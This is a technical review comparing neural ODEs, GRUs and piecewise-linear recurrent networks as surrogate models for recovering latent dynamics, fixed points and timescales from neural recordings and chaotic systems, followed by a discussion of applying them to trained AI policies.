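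The skip connection adds no parameters. With enough hidden units, a network without it could approximate the same map, so that network's poor performance probably reflects how hard it was to train. A state that moves steadily around a circle in 35 bins, as in the Arneodo data, moves by about 18% of the radius per bin. Before training, a model with the skip connection that predicts no change is wrong by 18% of the radius, while a model without it that predicts zero is wrong by 100%. During training, a 5% error in the update shifts the next state by about 0.9% of the radius, whereas a 5% error in the whole state shifts it by 5%, and such errors can accumulate over 70 bins.

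A GRU can also keep most of its previous state through its update gate. If that gate is fixed at 0.9 and the reset gate at 1, the GRU closely resembles the version without the larger network, which performed poorly. Keeping the old state was therefore not enough without a sufficiently flexible update.

Discretising the neural ODEs also cut their training time from roughly an hour to about 15 minutes, similar to the GRUs. The continuous version took longer because its solver had to evaluate the vector field more often.

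The ablation covered only one system and measured only the reconstruction of firing rates, so by itself it doesn't show that the discretised model recovers fixed points equally well.

The data also favoured models that add a small update to the previous state. All the simulated systems came from differential equations, sampled 35 or 70 times per period, so the state never moved far in one bin. A recurrent network's state can move much further in one step. If the network multiplies its state by −0.9 at each step, a prediction of no change is wrong by 190% of the state's size, while a prediction of zero is wrong by only 90%. The skip connection would then give the model a worse prediction to start from. These results are good evidence about smooth dynamics but weaker evidence about networks whose state makes large jumps.

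### Where neural ODEs also failed

With real recordings, nobody knows the true number of latent dimensions, so researchers often choose the number beyond which reconstruction stops improving much. This worked for neural ODEs on the Arneodo and Rössler systems, where the improvement levelled off at the correct three dimensions. On the Lorenz system, however, neural ODEs with five and ten dimensions reconstructed the spikes substantially better than those with three, so this method would have given too many dimensions.

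Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath suspect that chaos is responsible. The largest Lyapunov exponent is 1.09 for the Lorenz system, compared with 0.24 for Arneodo and 0.08 for Rössler, so small errors in the initial state grow faster in the Lorenz system. Extra dimensions might help the surrogate correct those errors. But the exponents are rates per unit of each system's own time, and the bins do not last equally long in the three systems. A better test would vary the strength of chaos within one system while holding the number of bins per period constant.

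Both kinds of surrogate also missed fixed points that the data did not cover. None found a Rössler fixed point far from the trajectories, and all struggled with the central Lorenz point, which few trajectories approached. A better architecture cannot reliably solve this problem, because many vector fields fit the same trajectories and differ elsewhere. With an artificial network, researchers can start extra runs near the missing points.

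### Readouts that hide latent activity

A neural ODE can still invent features if the readout ignores part of its latent state. Suppose the true state x stays at 1 throughout a segment, but the surrogate's vector field wrongly pulls x toward zero at a rate of 0.1. Adding a variable c that the readout ignores can hide the error:

dx/dt = −0.1x + c
dc/dt = 0

The encoder receives the whole segment, so it can set c to 0.1 and keep x at 1. Reconstruction improves even on validation data, because the encoder receives those segments too. But c doesn't correspond to anything in the true system. If c had to affect the predicted activity, it would make the predictions worse unless it matched something in the data.

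Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, found evidence that trained surrogates make use of such hidden variables. They measured how many latent directions a linear readout actually used with its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value of the readout matrix divided by the sum of all its singular values, and each singular value measures how strongly the readout transmits one latent direction. If four of ten singular values are equal and the other six are zero, the effective rank is 4. On Arneodo data that a linear readout could reproduce, neural ODEs reconstructed the activity best with more than three latent dimensions. With ten dimensions, however, the readout's effective rank averaged 3.74, so roughly six dimensions had little or no direct effect on the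 predicted rates.

Their model, ODIN, combines neural-ODE-style dynamics with a readout designed to be injective, so that different latent states produce different activity. The readout first pads the latent state with zeros until it has one entry per neuron. It then applies the same small network g 20 times:

y(k+1) = y(k) + 0.1·g(y(k))

The final y contains the logarithms of the firing rates. Because each change is small, subtracting the changes in reverse order approximately recovers the latent state. The readout is a flow computed with Euler steps. Flows cannot merge different states, a property that an injective readout requires but that limits flows as models of dynamics.

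Euler steps can break this property if g changes too sharply. The researchers did not enforce a limit on this, but they checked how well the reverse calculation recovered the latent state. The R² was 0.997 with three latent dimensions and 0.988 with ten, so the readout was nearly injective in practice.

The main test used 12 simulated neurons driven by the Arneodo system. The neurons had S-shaped response curves, ranging from almost linear to almost a step. The test compared three readouts, each with the same type of latent dynamics.

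| Readout | State R² with three latent dimensions | With more dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | remained below the other readouts' three-dimensional scores |
| Ordinary network | 0.89 | fell rapidly |
| Injective network | 0.93 | remained high |

When the surrogate had the correct number of dimensions, most of the improvement came from the nonlinear readout. Making the readout injective mattered more when the surrogate had too many dimensions, which is likely with real data. A different kind of invertible network gave similar results, so the benefit did not depend on the details of ODIN's readout.

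The readout also affected the fixed points. Three-dimensional surrogates with linear and injective readouts both had three fixed points in roughly the right places, but the one with the linear readout did not reproduce the rotation around the central point. The ordinary nonlinear readout did about as well as the injective one here. These matches are approximate, because the search accepted points with q up to 0.007 and merged points less than 1 apart.

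ODIN also provides some of the evidence missing from the ablation. It updates its latent state only once per time bin, using z(t+1) = z(t) + 0.1·MLP(z(t)), where MLP is a network with six hidden layers. A discretised model can therefore recover fixed points and their eigenvalues, at least in this system. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a survey, lists ODIN among continuous-time models and credits such models with preventing discretisation errors, but this description doesn't fit ODIN because it is a discrete map in practice.

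### Recordings from a monkey

Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues next applied ODIN to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey reaching around obstacles. They compared it with AutoLFADS, a version of LFADS that automatically searches for training settings, and GPFA, a method that extracts smooth latent trajectories without learning a vector field. The table shows how well each method predicted the spikes of neurons withheld from its encoder.

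| Model | Latent dimensions | Co-smoothing, bits per spike |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 10 | 0.333 |
| Neural ODE with linear readout | 25 | 0.287 |
| AutoLFADS | 10 | 0.237 |
| GPFA | 10 | 0.204 |

ODIN predicted the spikes best among these models, but AutoLFADS with 100 dimensions did better. In the researchers' simulations, better reconstruction often came with a less accurate latent state. This may also be true of the 100-dimensional model, but we can't tell from the monkey data because the true latent state is unknown. Some of the model's extra dimensions could describe real activity that ODIN missed.

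These results also don't isolate the effect of the dynamics, because ODIN and AutoLFADS have different readouts as well as different update rules. A neural ODE with an ordinary nonlinear readout predicted the spikes about as well as ODIN. A low-dimensional model can predict much of the activity in the recordings, but this doesn't show that its vector field is correct.

ODIN also models the recorded brain area as receiving no inputs during the movement. That assumption works fairly well for this dataset, but it would not suit most recordings or an agent that receives a new observation at every step.

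### Later tests and successors

Chaotic systems such as Arneodo's are useful for testing whether a surrogate can learn nonlinear motion, but Versteeg and colleagues argue in their toolkit paper that they are a limited test for neural computation, because they usually receive little or no input and do not perform a task. In the toolkit, the system to recover is a trained GRU, so a neural-ODE surrogate has to describe a network that updates in discrete steps.

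The earlier result, that a neural ODE works best at the obvious dimension, did not fully hold for the three-bit flip-flop network. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, an earlier version of the toolkit, a neural ODE with three dimensions reconstructed the network's activity substantially worse than one with eight. One dimension per bit may not be enough to describe the network's motion, since the pulses that switched Sussillo and Barak's network acted partly along other dimensions.

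GRU surrogates also did better on task-trained networks than their results on chaotic systems might suggest. Versteeg and colleagues report that the latent activity of GRU and LFADS surrogates closely resembled the flip-flop network's first three principal components. They also report that both surrogates captured the main structure of the activity on a set of 15 cognitive tasks, at least in the memory task they examined. These are visual comparisons of trajectories, which could look right even if the surrogates had extra features or the wrong fixed points. Even so, the results suggest that a standard GRU can be adequate for some purposes.

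Timescales need a separate check. *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, studied models of a task in which the subject weighs streams of clicks. The fitted models could match the data without preserving the characteristic timescales of the task-trained networks. A surrogate might therefore produce the correct choices on the recorded trials but lose evidence too quickly or too slowly on longer ones. In the thesis, state R² and cycle consistency were reliable only for low-dimensional models.

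FINDR, PLNDE's successor, adds random noise to the latent dynamics. In *Flow-field inference from neural data using deep recurrent networks*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that it was competitive with existing methods at capturing the responses of neurons in rats' frontal cortex. This is a more modest result than PLNDE's clear lead in simulations. When they trained FINDR to separate task-related activity from other activity, it produced low-dimensional vector fields that they could plot and compare with theories of decision-making. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* uses FINDR to test such theories and notes that the noise accounts for randomness in the decision process that contributes to errors. In a deterministic surrogate, the same variation would have to come from the initial state or the inputs.

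The direct comparison, ODIN and the toolkit all come from overlapping groups of researchers. An independent study comparing several recurrent cells with the same encoder, readout and training schedule would strengthen the case for neural-ODE-style updates.

Using a neural ODE doesn't guarantee a low-dimensional description, either. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics*, point out that neural ODEs in neuroscience often have so many variables and parameters that they are hard to interpret. They reduce such models to spectral submanifolds, low-dimensional surfaces that attract nearby states and that a state on the surface never leaves. At a fixed point, the surface lines up with selected eigenvectors. For example, take

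dx/dt = −0.1x
dy/dt = −y + x²

The variable y changes quickly, so the state soon approaches the curve y = 1.25x² and then moves slowly along it toward zero. The variable x alone describes this slow motion. A trained neural ODE can be simplified in the same way, but any errors in its slow dynamics will remain in the simplified model.

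## Do better discrete-time models do as well?

In the 2022 ablation, a neural ODE lost no accuracy when it took a single step per time bin, so discrete time alone does not explain the GRU's poor results. Piecewise-linear recurrent networks are also discrete-time models, but unlike the general-purpose GRU, they are meant for reconstructing dynamical systems. Brändle and colleagues, who work in the group that develops these networks, state that neural ODEs do not perform as well as they do.

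### Why piecewise-linear networks need extra units

A piecewise-linear recurrent network is the kind of ReLU network whose fixed points SCYFI computes exactly:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + W max(z(t), 0) + c

Here z is the surrogate's latent state. The matrix A is diagonal, so it carries over a fraction of each unit's old value.

This rule can bend only where a latent variable crosses zero. A single unit therefore has one bend and at most two isolated fixed points, while a one-bit memory needs three. A piecewise-linear version of the memory is

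h(t+1) = max(2h(t) + 1, 0) − max(2h(t) − 1, 0) − 1

which has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. Writing it in the standard form takes two units, p = 2h + 1 and q = 2h − 1:

p(t+1) = 2 max(p(t), 0) − 2 max(q(t), 0) − 1
q(t+1) = 2 max(p(t), 0) − 2 max(q(t), 0) − 3

After one step, q always equals p − 2, so the state moves along a line. The second latent variable stores no extra information and only adds another bend. The GRU has a similar problem.

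Two later designs separate the number of bends from the number of latent variables. Brenner, Hess and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gave each unit several ReLUs with different thresholds, and obtained better reconstructions with fewer dimensions on several benchmark systems. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* adds a hidden layer:

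z(t+1) = A z(t) + W₁ max(W₂ z(t) + c₂, 0) + c₁

The one-bit memory then needs only one latent variable and two hidden ReLUs. With three latent variables and 128 hidden ReLUs, this network has 902 parameters, and the neural ODE that did well on the Arneodo system has 899. The three extra parameters are the diagonal of A. If A is the identity matrix, the rule is the discretised neural ODE from the ablation with ReLU in place of tanh.

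### Training on chaotic data

The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, is the standard test for these networks:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

With these constants, the largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.91 per unit of time. If the data are sampled every 0.01 units, a small error grows by a factor of about 1.2 over 16 steps, 6 over 200 steps and 8,600 over 1,000 steps. The training gradients grow in the same way because they contain the product of the Jacobians at all the steps.

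Training the network to predict only the next step would avoid this growth but barely penalise errors that matter in the long run. If the true multiplier is 0.99 and the network learns 0.98, its next state is wrong by only 1%, but after 100 steps 13% of a displacement remains instead of 37%.

Sparse teacher forcing is a compromise between correcting the network at every step and never correcting it. Some of the latent variables directly represent the observed variables, and every τ steps the training procedure overwrites them with the recorded values. Between these corrections, the network runs on its own predictions. Brändle and colleagues used τ = 16 for the Lorenz system, in sequences of 200 steps. After training, the model runs without correction.

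### Few regions instead of few dimensions

In *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) applied ReLU to only a few units and left the others linear. A network of 20 units has at most four linear regions if two units use ReLU, compared with at most about a million if all of them do.

Three regions were enough to capture the overall structure of the Lorenz attractor. The true system has two outer fixed points with a saddle between them. Near an outer point, the state spirals outward, getting about 6% farther away with each turn. When it reaches the middle, the saddle sends it to one side or the other. The trained network had an unstable spiral in each of two regions and the saddle in the third. Two regions were enough for the Rössler system. Both results match minimal piecewise-linear models that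 other researchers had built by hand.

The networks also had nearly the same fixed points and largest eigenvalues across 20 training runs, whereas ordinary piecewise-linear networks divided up the attractor differently from run to run. The smallest networks did not reproduce the attractors' exact shape, and an almost perfect match to the Rössler attractor required ten ReLUs.

A network with few regions can still have many dimensions. These networks had at least 20 latent variables for systems with three variables, and *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses 100 latent variables for 20 observed ones. A fixed point in a 20-unit network has 20 eigenvalues, and at most three of them can correspond to eigenvalues of the Lorenz system.

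A researcher gets a complete list of fixed points. With two ReLUs there are only four equations to solve, so the list doesn't depend on where a search starts. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) analyzes a 15-unit network with six ReLUs that had learned to choose between two options. It locates the saddle between the two choices and also computes the boundary between their basins of attraction.

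Brenner and Koppe (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, measured how many ReLUs different tasks require. On IMDb film reviews, a network with linear dynamics did about as well as one with 100 ReLUs, which fits the earlier evidence that counting positive and negative words is enough on that dataset. Tasks that depend on context need at least one ReLU. For example, suppose a network receives a stimulus s between −1 and 1 and must output s if the context c is 0 and −s if c is 1. A linear network can only add the effects of s and c, so it can't reverse the effect of s. One ReLU is enough:

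output = 2 max(s + 2 − 4c, 0) − 4(1 − c) − s

Linear networks solved only two of 11 cognitive tasks, and adding a single ReLU improved performance on nearly all the tasks. With 20 training examples per task, networks with one to eight ReLUs did better than fully nonlinear ones, but with 500 examples the fully nonlinear networks did best. Most of these networks were trained on the tasks, so the results show what the tasks require rather than what a surrogate would recover from another network's activity.

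### A comparison with neural ODEs

Brändle and colleagues compared the discrete-time network with a continuous-time version and a neural ODE. For the Lorenz system, they gave each model 20 latent variables and ten ReLUs, and trained all three with sparse teacher forcing.

The continuous-time version uses the piecewise-linear rule as a vector field. Within each region, the solution is a known sum of exponentials, so the algorithm only has to find when the state crosses into the next region. For example, if a variable starts at 1 and follows dz/dt = −z − 1, then z(t) = −1 + 2e^(−t), which crosses zero at t = ln 2, about 0.69. Because the method needs no step-by-step numerical solver, it avoids the false growth and decay rates that a solver can introduce.

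The table shows median results on the Lorenz system. D_stsp measures error in the attractor's shape, and D_H measures error in the frequencies of its fluctuations. Prediction time is given in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, which is about 110 steps here. Tsit5 is a Runge–Kutta solver that adjusts its step length.

| Model | D_stsp | D_H | Prediction time | Training time |
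|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete piecewise-linear | 0.24 | 0.079 | 1.4 | 5 s |
| Neural ODE, Tsit5 | 0.30 | 0.085 | 1.4 | 107 s |
| Continuous piecewise-linear | 0.37 | 0.116 | 1.3 | 33 s |
| Neural ODE, Euler | 0.42 | 0.109 | 0.8 | 42 s |
| Neural ODE, RK4 | 0.57 | 0.120 | 1.2 | 154 s |

The discrete network trained about 23 times as fast as the best neural ODE, although the timing test processed sequences one at a time and the ratio could differ in normal use. The two models had the same prediction time. The discrete network's attractor error was 0.06 lower, but this is weak evidence of better accuracy because the errors varied between runs by about 0.06 for the discrete network and 0.11 for the neural ODE. Brändle and colleagues report a significant difference between the discrete and continuous piecewise-linear networks, but no test of the discrete network against the neural ODE. The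 Euler results are also too favourable because they include only the four to six runs out of ten that did not diverge.

Other results support the general claim better. With only two ReLUs, the attractor error was 3.8 for the discrete network and at least 9.3 for the neural ODEs. On voltage recordings from a cortical neuron, the error was 3.9 for the discrete network, 4.0 for its continuous version, 5.4 for the neural ODE with RK4, and 6.5 for the neural ODE with Tsit5. The discrete network's 3.9 excludes two of its ten runs, which diverged.

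The comparison shows that a discrete-time model can reconstruct a smooth chaotic system at least as well as a continuous-time model of the same size. It does not show which model gives the most economical description. Every model used 20 latent variables for a three-dimensional system, so each could have learned features that the system lacks, and neither D_stsp nor D_H would reveal them. The neural ODE also had only ten ReLUs, so it could not benefit from the large hidden layer that had helped it in the tests against GRUs.

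### Jumps and gaps in the data

Brändle and colleagues also simulated a neuron whose voltage climbs steadily to a threshold and then resets to zero. They gave the models either every time step or a random 10% of the steps. The discrete network needs evenly spaced data, so they filled the gaps by linear interpolation.

| Model | D_stsp, every step | D_stsp, 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete piecewise-linear | 3.3 | 15.3 |
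| Continuous piecewise-linear | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Neural ODE, Euler | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| Neural ODE, RK4 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Neural ODE, Tsit5 | 6 | 7.5 |

With complete data, the two piecewise-linear networks did about equally well, and the neural ODE with Tsit5, the best solver on the Lorenz system, did worst. A smooth flow has trouble reproducing sudden resets. The Euler model had the lowest error, but four of its ten runs diverged.

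The discrete network failed when the researchers kept only 10% of the time steps, probably in part because linear interpolation across the gaps turned sudden resets into gradual declines. When they kept 20%, its error fell to 6.3, close to the continuous version's 6.0. The continuous models also did better on irregular heart-rate measurements. For the patient with the most data, the squared prediction error was 1.5 for the continuous piecewise-linear network, 1.6 for the neural ODE with RK4 and 3.0 for the discrete network.

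### Simplifying a trained model by its fixed points

Networks with very few ReLUs are hard to train, even when they could represent the dynamics. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) therefore trains a larger network first and then removes ReLUs from it, using the network's fixed points as a guide.

The rule is linear within each region, so a region normally contains at most one fixed point. A model that reproduces Q fixed points therefore needs at least Q regions, which requires at least log₂ Q ReLUs, rounded up. The one-bit memory has three fixed points and needs two ReLUs. A three-bit memory with 27 fixed points needs at least five.

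Tamura and Tanaka start with a trained network that has ten ReLUs, compute its fixed points and record which regions its trajectories visit. Making one ReLU linear removes a bend and merges the regions on either side of it. The method allows this only if it doesn't merge two regions that contain different fixed points. For each simplified model, the researchers then replace the chosen ReLUs gradually with

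(1 − a) max(x, 0) + a x

where a rises from 0 to 1 over 200 rounds of training. Meanwhile, the simplified model learns to follow the states of the original.

The table shows how often this approach and direct training each produced a working minimal model. The Chua and Dadras systems are chaotic and have several fixed points.

| System | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chua, 5 fixed points | 23% | 82% |
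| Chua, 7 fixed points | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 9 fixed points | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras, 5 fixed points | 0% | 15% |
| Two-bit memory, 4 ReLUs | 48% | 92% |
| Three-bit memory, 6 ReLUs | 29% | 78% |

The method preserves the fixed points of the larger network, whether or not they are correct. For the Dadras system, the larger networks had already misplaced some, and the simplified models placed only 22% of the fixed points correctly. In the memory tasks, the successful models placed the stable points correctly but put only about half of the saddles where the researchers expected them. A network can store bits with its saddles elsewhere, so their positions matter less for the task than they would for a surrogate of a particular network.

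Removing a ReLU does not reduce the number of dimensions, because the unit remains in the model as a linear one.

### Many units with a few latent variables

Low-rank networks do reduce the number of dimensions. In the rank-two memory networks described earlier, two numbers determined the activity of 100 units. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, use the same idea to build networks with chosen dynamics. They start with n units that follow

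du/dt = −u + W tanh(u) + I

and set W = ΓV, where Γ has n rows and k columns and V has k rows and n columns. They also set I = Γg + b. If the state starts on the k-dimensional surface u = Γy + b, it stays there, and y follows

dy/dt = −y + V tanh(Γy + b) + g

Apart from the term −y, this is the vector field of a neural ODE with k latent variables and n hidden units. It has the same number of parameters, 899 for k = 3 and n = 128. Euler steps turn it into a discrete-time recurrent network that adds a small update to its previous state. A neural ODE and a recurrent network can therefore be the same model. The latent dimension depends on whether the network's weights confine its state to a few directions.

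Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues add noise through Γ as well, so that it never pushes the state off the surface. They embedded a noisy oscillator in 64 units, the Lorenz system in 512 and the Dadras system in 1,024. They also built networks that switch between attractors in response to an input or cycle through them in a set order. However, they trained the networks to match vector fields whose equations they already knew, so the results show what low-rank networks can represent but don't show how well they would recover unknown dynamics from recorded activity.

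### Tiny networks that predict choices

Recurrent cells can also work well with very few units if they only have to reproduce simple behaviour. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks of one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. These networks often predicted choices better than standard cognitive models and about as well as larger networks. For one-unit networks, the researchers could plot how each combination of choice and reward changed the state.

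This is consistent with the GRU's poor results on chaotic systems, because predicting the next choice is much easier than reconstructing the activity of many neurons. A choice in these tasks may depend on little more than a slowly changing preference, which one unit can store. A tiny network can also predict choices accurately without matching the dynamics of the brain that produced them.

### Capacity, training or continuous time?

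The GRU's weakness comes from its update rule, and perhaps from how researchers trained it, but not from discrete time. The ablation is still the clearest evidence that capacity matters. Hidden layers and low-rank weights provide it without adding latent variables. The evidence that adding an update to the previous state helps also comes from the ablation, because none of the piecewise-linear comparisons tested this separately.

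Training may matter more than whether the model is discrete or continuous. Brändle and colleagues also tested a latent ODE, which combines a neural ODE with an encoder that reads the observed sequence, but trained it without sparse teacher forcing. Its best attractor error on the Lorenz system was 14.3, against a median of 0.30 for the neural ODE with Tsit5, and it usually diverged or settled at a fixed point. The encoder and other details also differed, so teacher forcing may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is far larger than any between the discrete and continuous models on the same data.

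The advantage in finding fixed points comes from ReLU, not from discrete time. Brändle and colleagues were also able to apply SCYFI to their neural ODE because it used ReLUs. Continuous time helped most clearly when observations were missing or unevenly spaced. That matters for medical records, but less for artificial recurrent networks, because a researcher can record the network's state at every step.

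## Do results from neuroscience carry over to trained AI policies?

Only some results from neuroscience carry over to trained policies, because we know a trained policy's rules but not a brain circuit's. Warnings about missing data therefore matter much less for policies. It is still unclear whether a small model can stand in for a large network, and researchers have hardly tested this on agents.

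| | Brain recording | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | noisy signals from some of the neurons | exact values of every unit |
| Inputs | mostly unknown | every observation on record |
| Jacobian | estimated from a fitted model | computed exactly at any state |
| Time | continuous, sampled at intervals | discrete steps with nothing in between |
| Intervention | limited to what stimulation can reach | any change to any entry of the state |

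Intervening on a brain can interfere with recording from it. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) analyses recordings from electrodes inside the human skull. Electrical stimulation saturates the channels at the stimulated sites, so the analysis has to exclude them. With a policy, a researcher can change one unit, record all of them, then restore the original state and try a different change.

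In the comparisons between neural ODEs and GRUs, the encoder had to infer each starting state from simulated spikes, so the GRU's stray motion at the start of segments may shrink when the starting state is known exactly. But the comparisons covered only smooth motion, whereas a policy's state can jump.

### What missing neurons do to the inferred mechanism

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) built two networks that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, and the other was a chain that passes activity from one pattern to the next, much like the earlier chain of ten units. They recorded 5% of each network's neurons and fitted a linear surrogate with five latent variables.

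Both fits were excellent, and both surrogates were approximate line attractors. In each, the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest. A line attractor was the right description of the first network but not of the chain, whose weight matrix has only zero eigenvalues.

The error arises because, when the recording covers only the last part of a long chain, the first recorded neuron receives slow activity from unrecorded neurons. Qian and colleagues proved that, as the chain gets longer, the surrogate reproduces this activity by giving that neuron a connection to itself with a weight approaching 1, so that the neuron acts as a memory by itself.

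The errors were worse in nonlinear networks. Models fitted to recordings of 5% or 10% of the neurons in networks with low-rank weights had limit cycles that the real networks lacked. This happened with four fitting methods, and adding hidden units to represent the unrecorded neurons did not solve the problem.

Dinc, Shai and colleagues (2023) had reported that CORNN, one of the four methods, could reproduce attractors even when most neurons were missing. The two results are compatible because CORNN's tests included a three-bit flip-flop network, which has real attractors, and Qian and colleagues also found that surrogates recover real line attractors from few neurons. However, a surrogate may also find attractors in a network whose activity is slow for another reason.

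Even knowing the true equations would not fully make up for missing neurons. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that latent dynamics reconstructed from a very sparse sample of neurons can still vary widely around the truth. But knowing which connections exist can help. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), a model fitted to a simulated zebrafish circuit largely missed the signals from one group of neurons to another and relied on false recurrent dynamics instead. A second model, given a list of the possible connections between the groups but not their strengths, recovered the signs and relative strengths. When both models were pushed into an extreme state and left to recover, the first oscillated and decayed at the wrong rates, while the second closely followed the true circuit.

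Every unit in a policy can be recorded, and its connections are known. In the linear case that Qian and colleagues analysed, recording every neuron for long enough recovers the true weights. But a surrogate with few latent variables can still produce a false attractor, because it has too few variables to form a long chain. For example, a surrogate that models the ten-unit chain with one linear latent variable needs a multiplier of about 0.93 to retain half of an input after ten steps, although the chain's own eigenvalues are all zero. Qian and colleagues warn that the common practice of choosing the smallest latent dimension that explains enough variance favours this kind of error. With a policy, comparing the surrogate's eigenvalues with those of the exact Jacobian would expose it.

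Exact states don't guarantee a correct rule, either. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) found that, for models trained on the current and voltage of a standard model neuron, recovering the hidden states did not prove that a model had the right mechanism.

### Compressing a network whose rules are known

A researcher can search a trained policy's own update rule for fixed points and compute the Jacobian at each one. Fitting a surrogate first would only add errors. A surrogate is therefore useful mainly for compression, if it can replace hundreds of interacting units with a few variables that a person can understand.

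Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reduced the slow dynamics of a 100-unit network trained on the context-dependent decision task to one variable. They used the network's fixed points to find a slow curve that attracts nearby states, then described the motion along it with a fifth-degree polynomial, holding the inputs constant. Once the fast initial motion had died away, this model reproduced the full network's trajectories with a normalised error of about 0.03.

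The reduced model also suggested a different explanation of the decision. With the sensory input on, the curve has two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. A simple equation with the same arrangement is

dη/dt = η − η³ + s

where η is the position along the curve and s is the input. With s = 0, the boundary between the choices is at 0. With s = 0.2, it moves to about −0.21, so a state at −0.1 that would have gone to the negative choice now goes to the positive one. In the trained network, the input similarly moved the boundary. For one weak input, the direct push along the curve pointed toward the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly because its state was on the right side of the boundary.

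This method gives a differential equation without training a neural ODE. It works best when a few directions are much slower than the rest. The main analysis held the input constant, but an agent's observations rarely stay constant.

### A decision network with two units

The closest existing test of compression on a network that makes decisions used a discrete-time surrogate. In *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020) trained a vanilla RNN with 50 units on a task designed for mice. On each trial, a stimulus appears on the left or right, and the network has to report which. Within a block of 20 to 100 trials, the stimulus appears on one side 80% of the time, and the favoured side switches without warning when the next block starts. The network therefore has to estimate both the side of the current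 stimulus and the side that the block favours.

Two principal components accounted for 89% of the variance in the hidden state. A classifier identified the favoured side with 82.6% accuracy from all 50 units and 82.5% from those two components, so the other dimensions added almost nothing to its accuracy.

The researchers then projected the hidden states onto two directions, one for each estimate, and trained a two-unit RNN to follow the projected states. They minimised

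Σ |z(t) − f(A ẑ(t−1) + B o(t))|²

where z is the projected state, ẑ is the small network's own state, o is the input and f is tanh. The small network ran on its own predictions and received the same inputs as the original. Its fitted recurrent weights were

| | From stimulus estimate | From block estimate |
|---|---|---|
| To stimulus estimate | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| To block estimate | 0.19 | 0.84 |

The two estimates reinforce each other. This helps the network expect the stimulus on the favoured side, but it also makes evidence from one trial shift the block estimate too much. The original network makes the same error. The eigenvalues of this matrix are about 0.98 and 0.40, so without input, a displacement along the slow direction decays with a time constant of about 40 steps. This figure is imprecise because the published weights are rounded. Schaeffer and colleagues described the original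 network as having a line attractor when there is no input, which the small network approximates with slow decay.

The two-unit network answered 86.9% of trials correctly, compared with 85.5% for the original. Two variables are therefore enough for the task, but the score is not evidence of a perfect copy, which would make the same mistakes as the original. The researchers could also adjust the size of the output weights, which affected the score.

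A two-unit network trained directly on the task failed to recognise the blocks, even with four times as many training steps. A small network may therefore be able to represent a solution that it can't easily learn through direct training, which is a good reason to train a large network first and then compress it.

The task only partly tests an agent's feedback loop. The network decided when to answer and received a reward signal, but its answers did not affect where the next stimulus appeared, and the reward signal had little effect on its state. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested trying the method in reinforcement learning.

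### Timescales that a good fit can miss

The click-counting thesis, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, comes closer to testing neural ODEs on an artificial decision-maker, and its models could fit well but still get the timescales wrong. Short trials make this error easy to miss. After 50 steps, 90% of a click's effect remains if the time constant is 500 steps, and 95% remains if it is 1,000. After 500 steps, the figures are 37% and 61%. For a policy, the exact Jacobian can be used to check the timescales without longer trials.

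### Has anyone fitted a neural ODE to a trained policy?

No published study appears to have fitted a neural ODE to the hidden states of an already trained reinforcement-learning policy. Researchers have used neural ODEs in reinforcement learning for other purposes:

- *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023) builds a continuous-time version of the GRU into the agent itself, to help it infer what it cannot observe.
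- *ODE Policy* (2026) uses a neural ODE to generate a robot's actions.
- *Neural ODE and SDE Models for Adaptation and Planning* (2026) models the environment, so that the agent can plan.
- Ghanem and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Flowing Through States*, add a penalty during training that makes an agent's internal representations follow an ODE. This improved performance in several Atari games and grid worlds.

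These studies show that differential equations can help build an agent, but not whether such equations can describe an agent trained without them.

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026) analyses trained agents with fitted dynamical models, but these models are linear descriptions of behaviour. The models' stability and controllability (how far inputs can steer them) changed as the agents trained. In some cases, they changed while the reward was flat, before it rose with further training.

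Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) set the best precedent for testing a description of an agent's memory. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, they compressed the hidden states of trained agents into a code whose entries could only be −1, 0 or 1. They then made each agent's memory pass through this code at every step and measured the score. They did the same for the features that the agent extracted from its observations. One agent could play Pong perfectly with three memory states and ten distinct observations.

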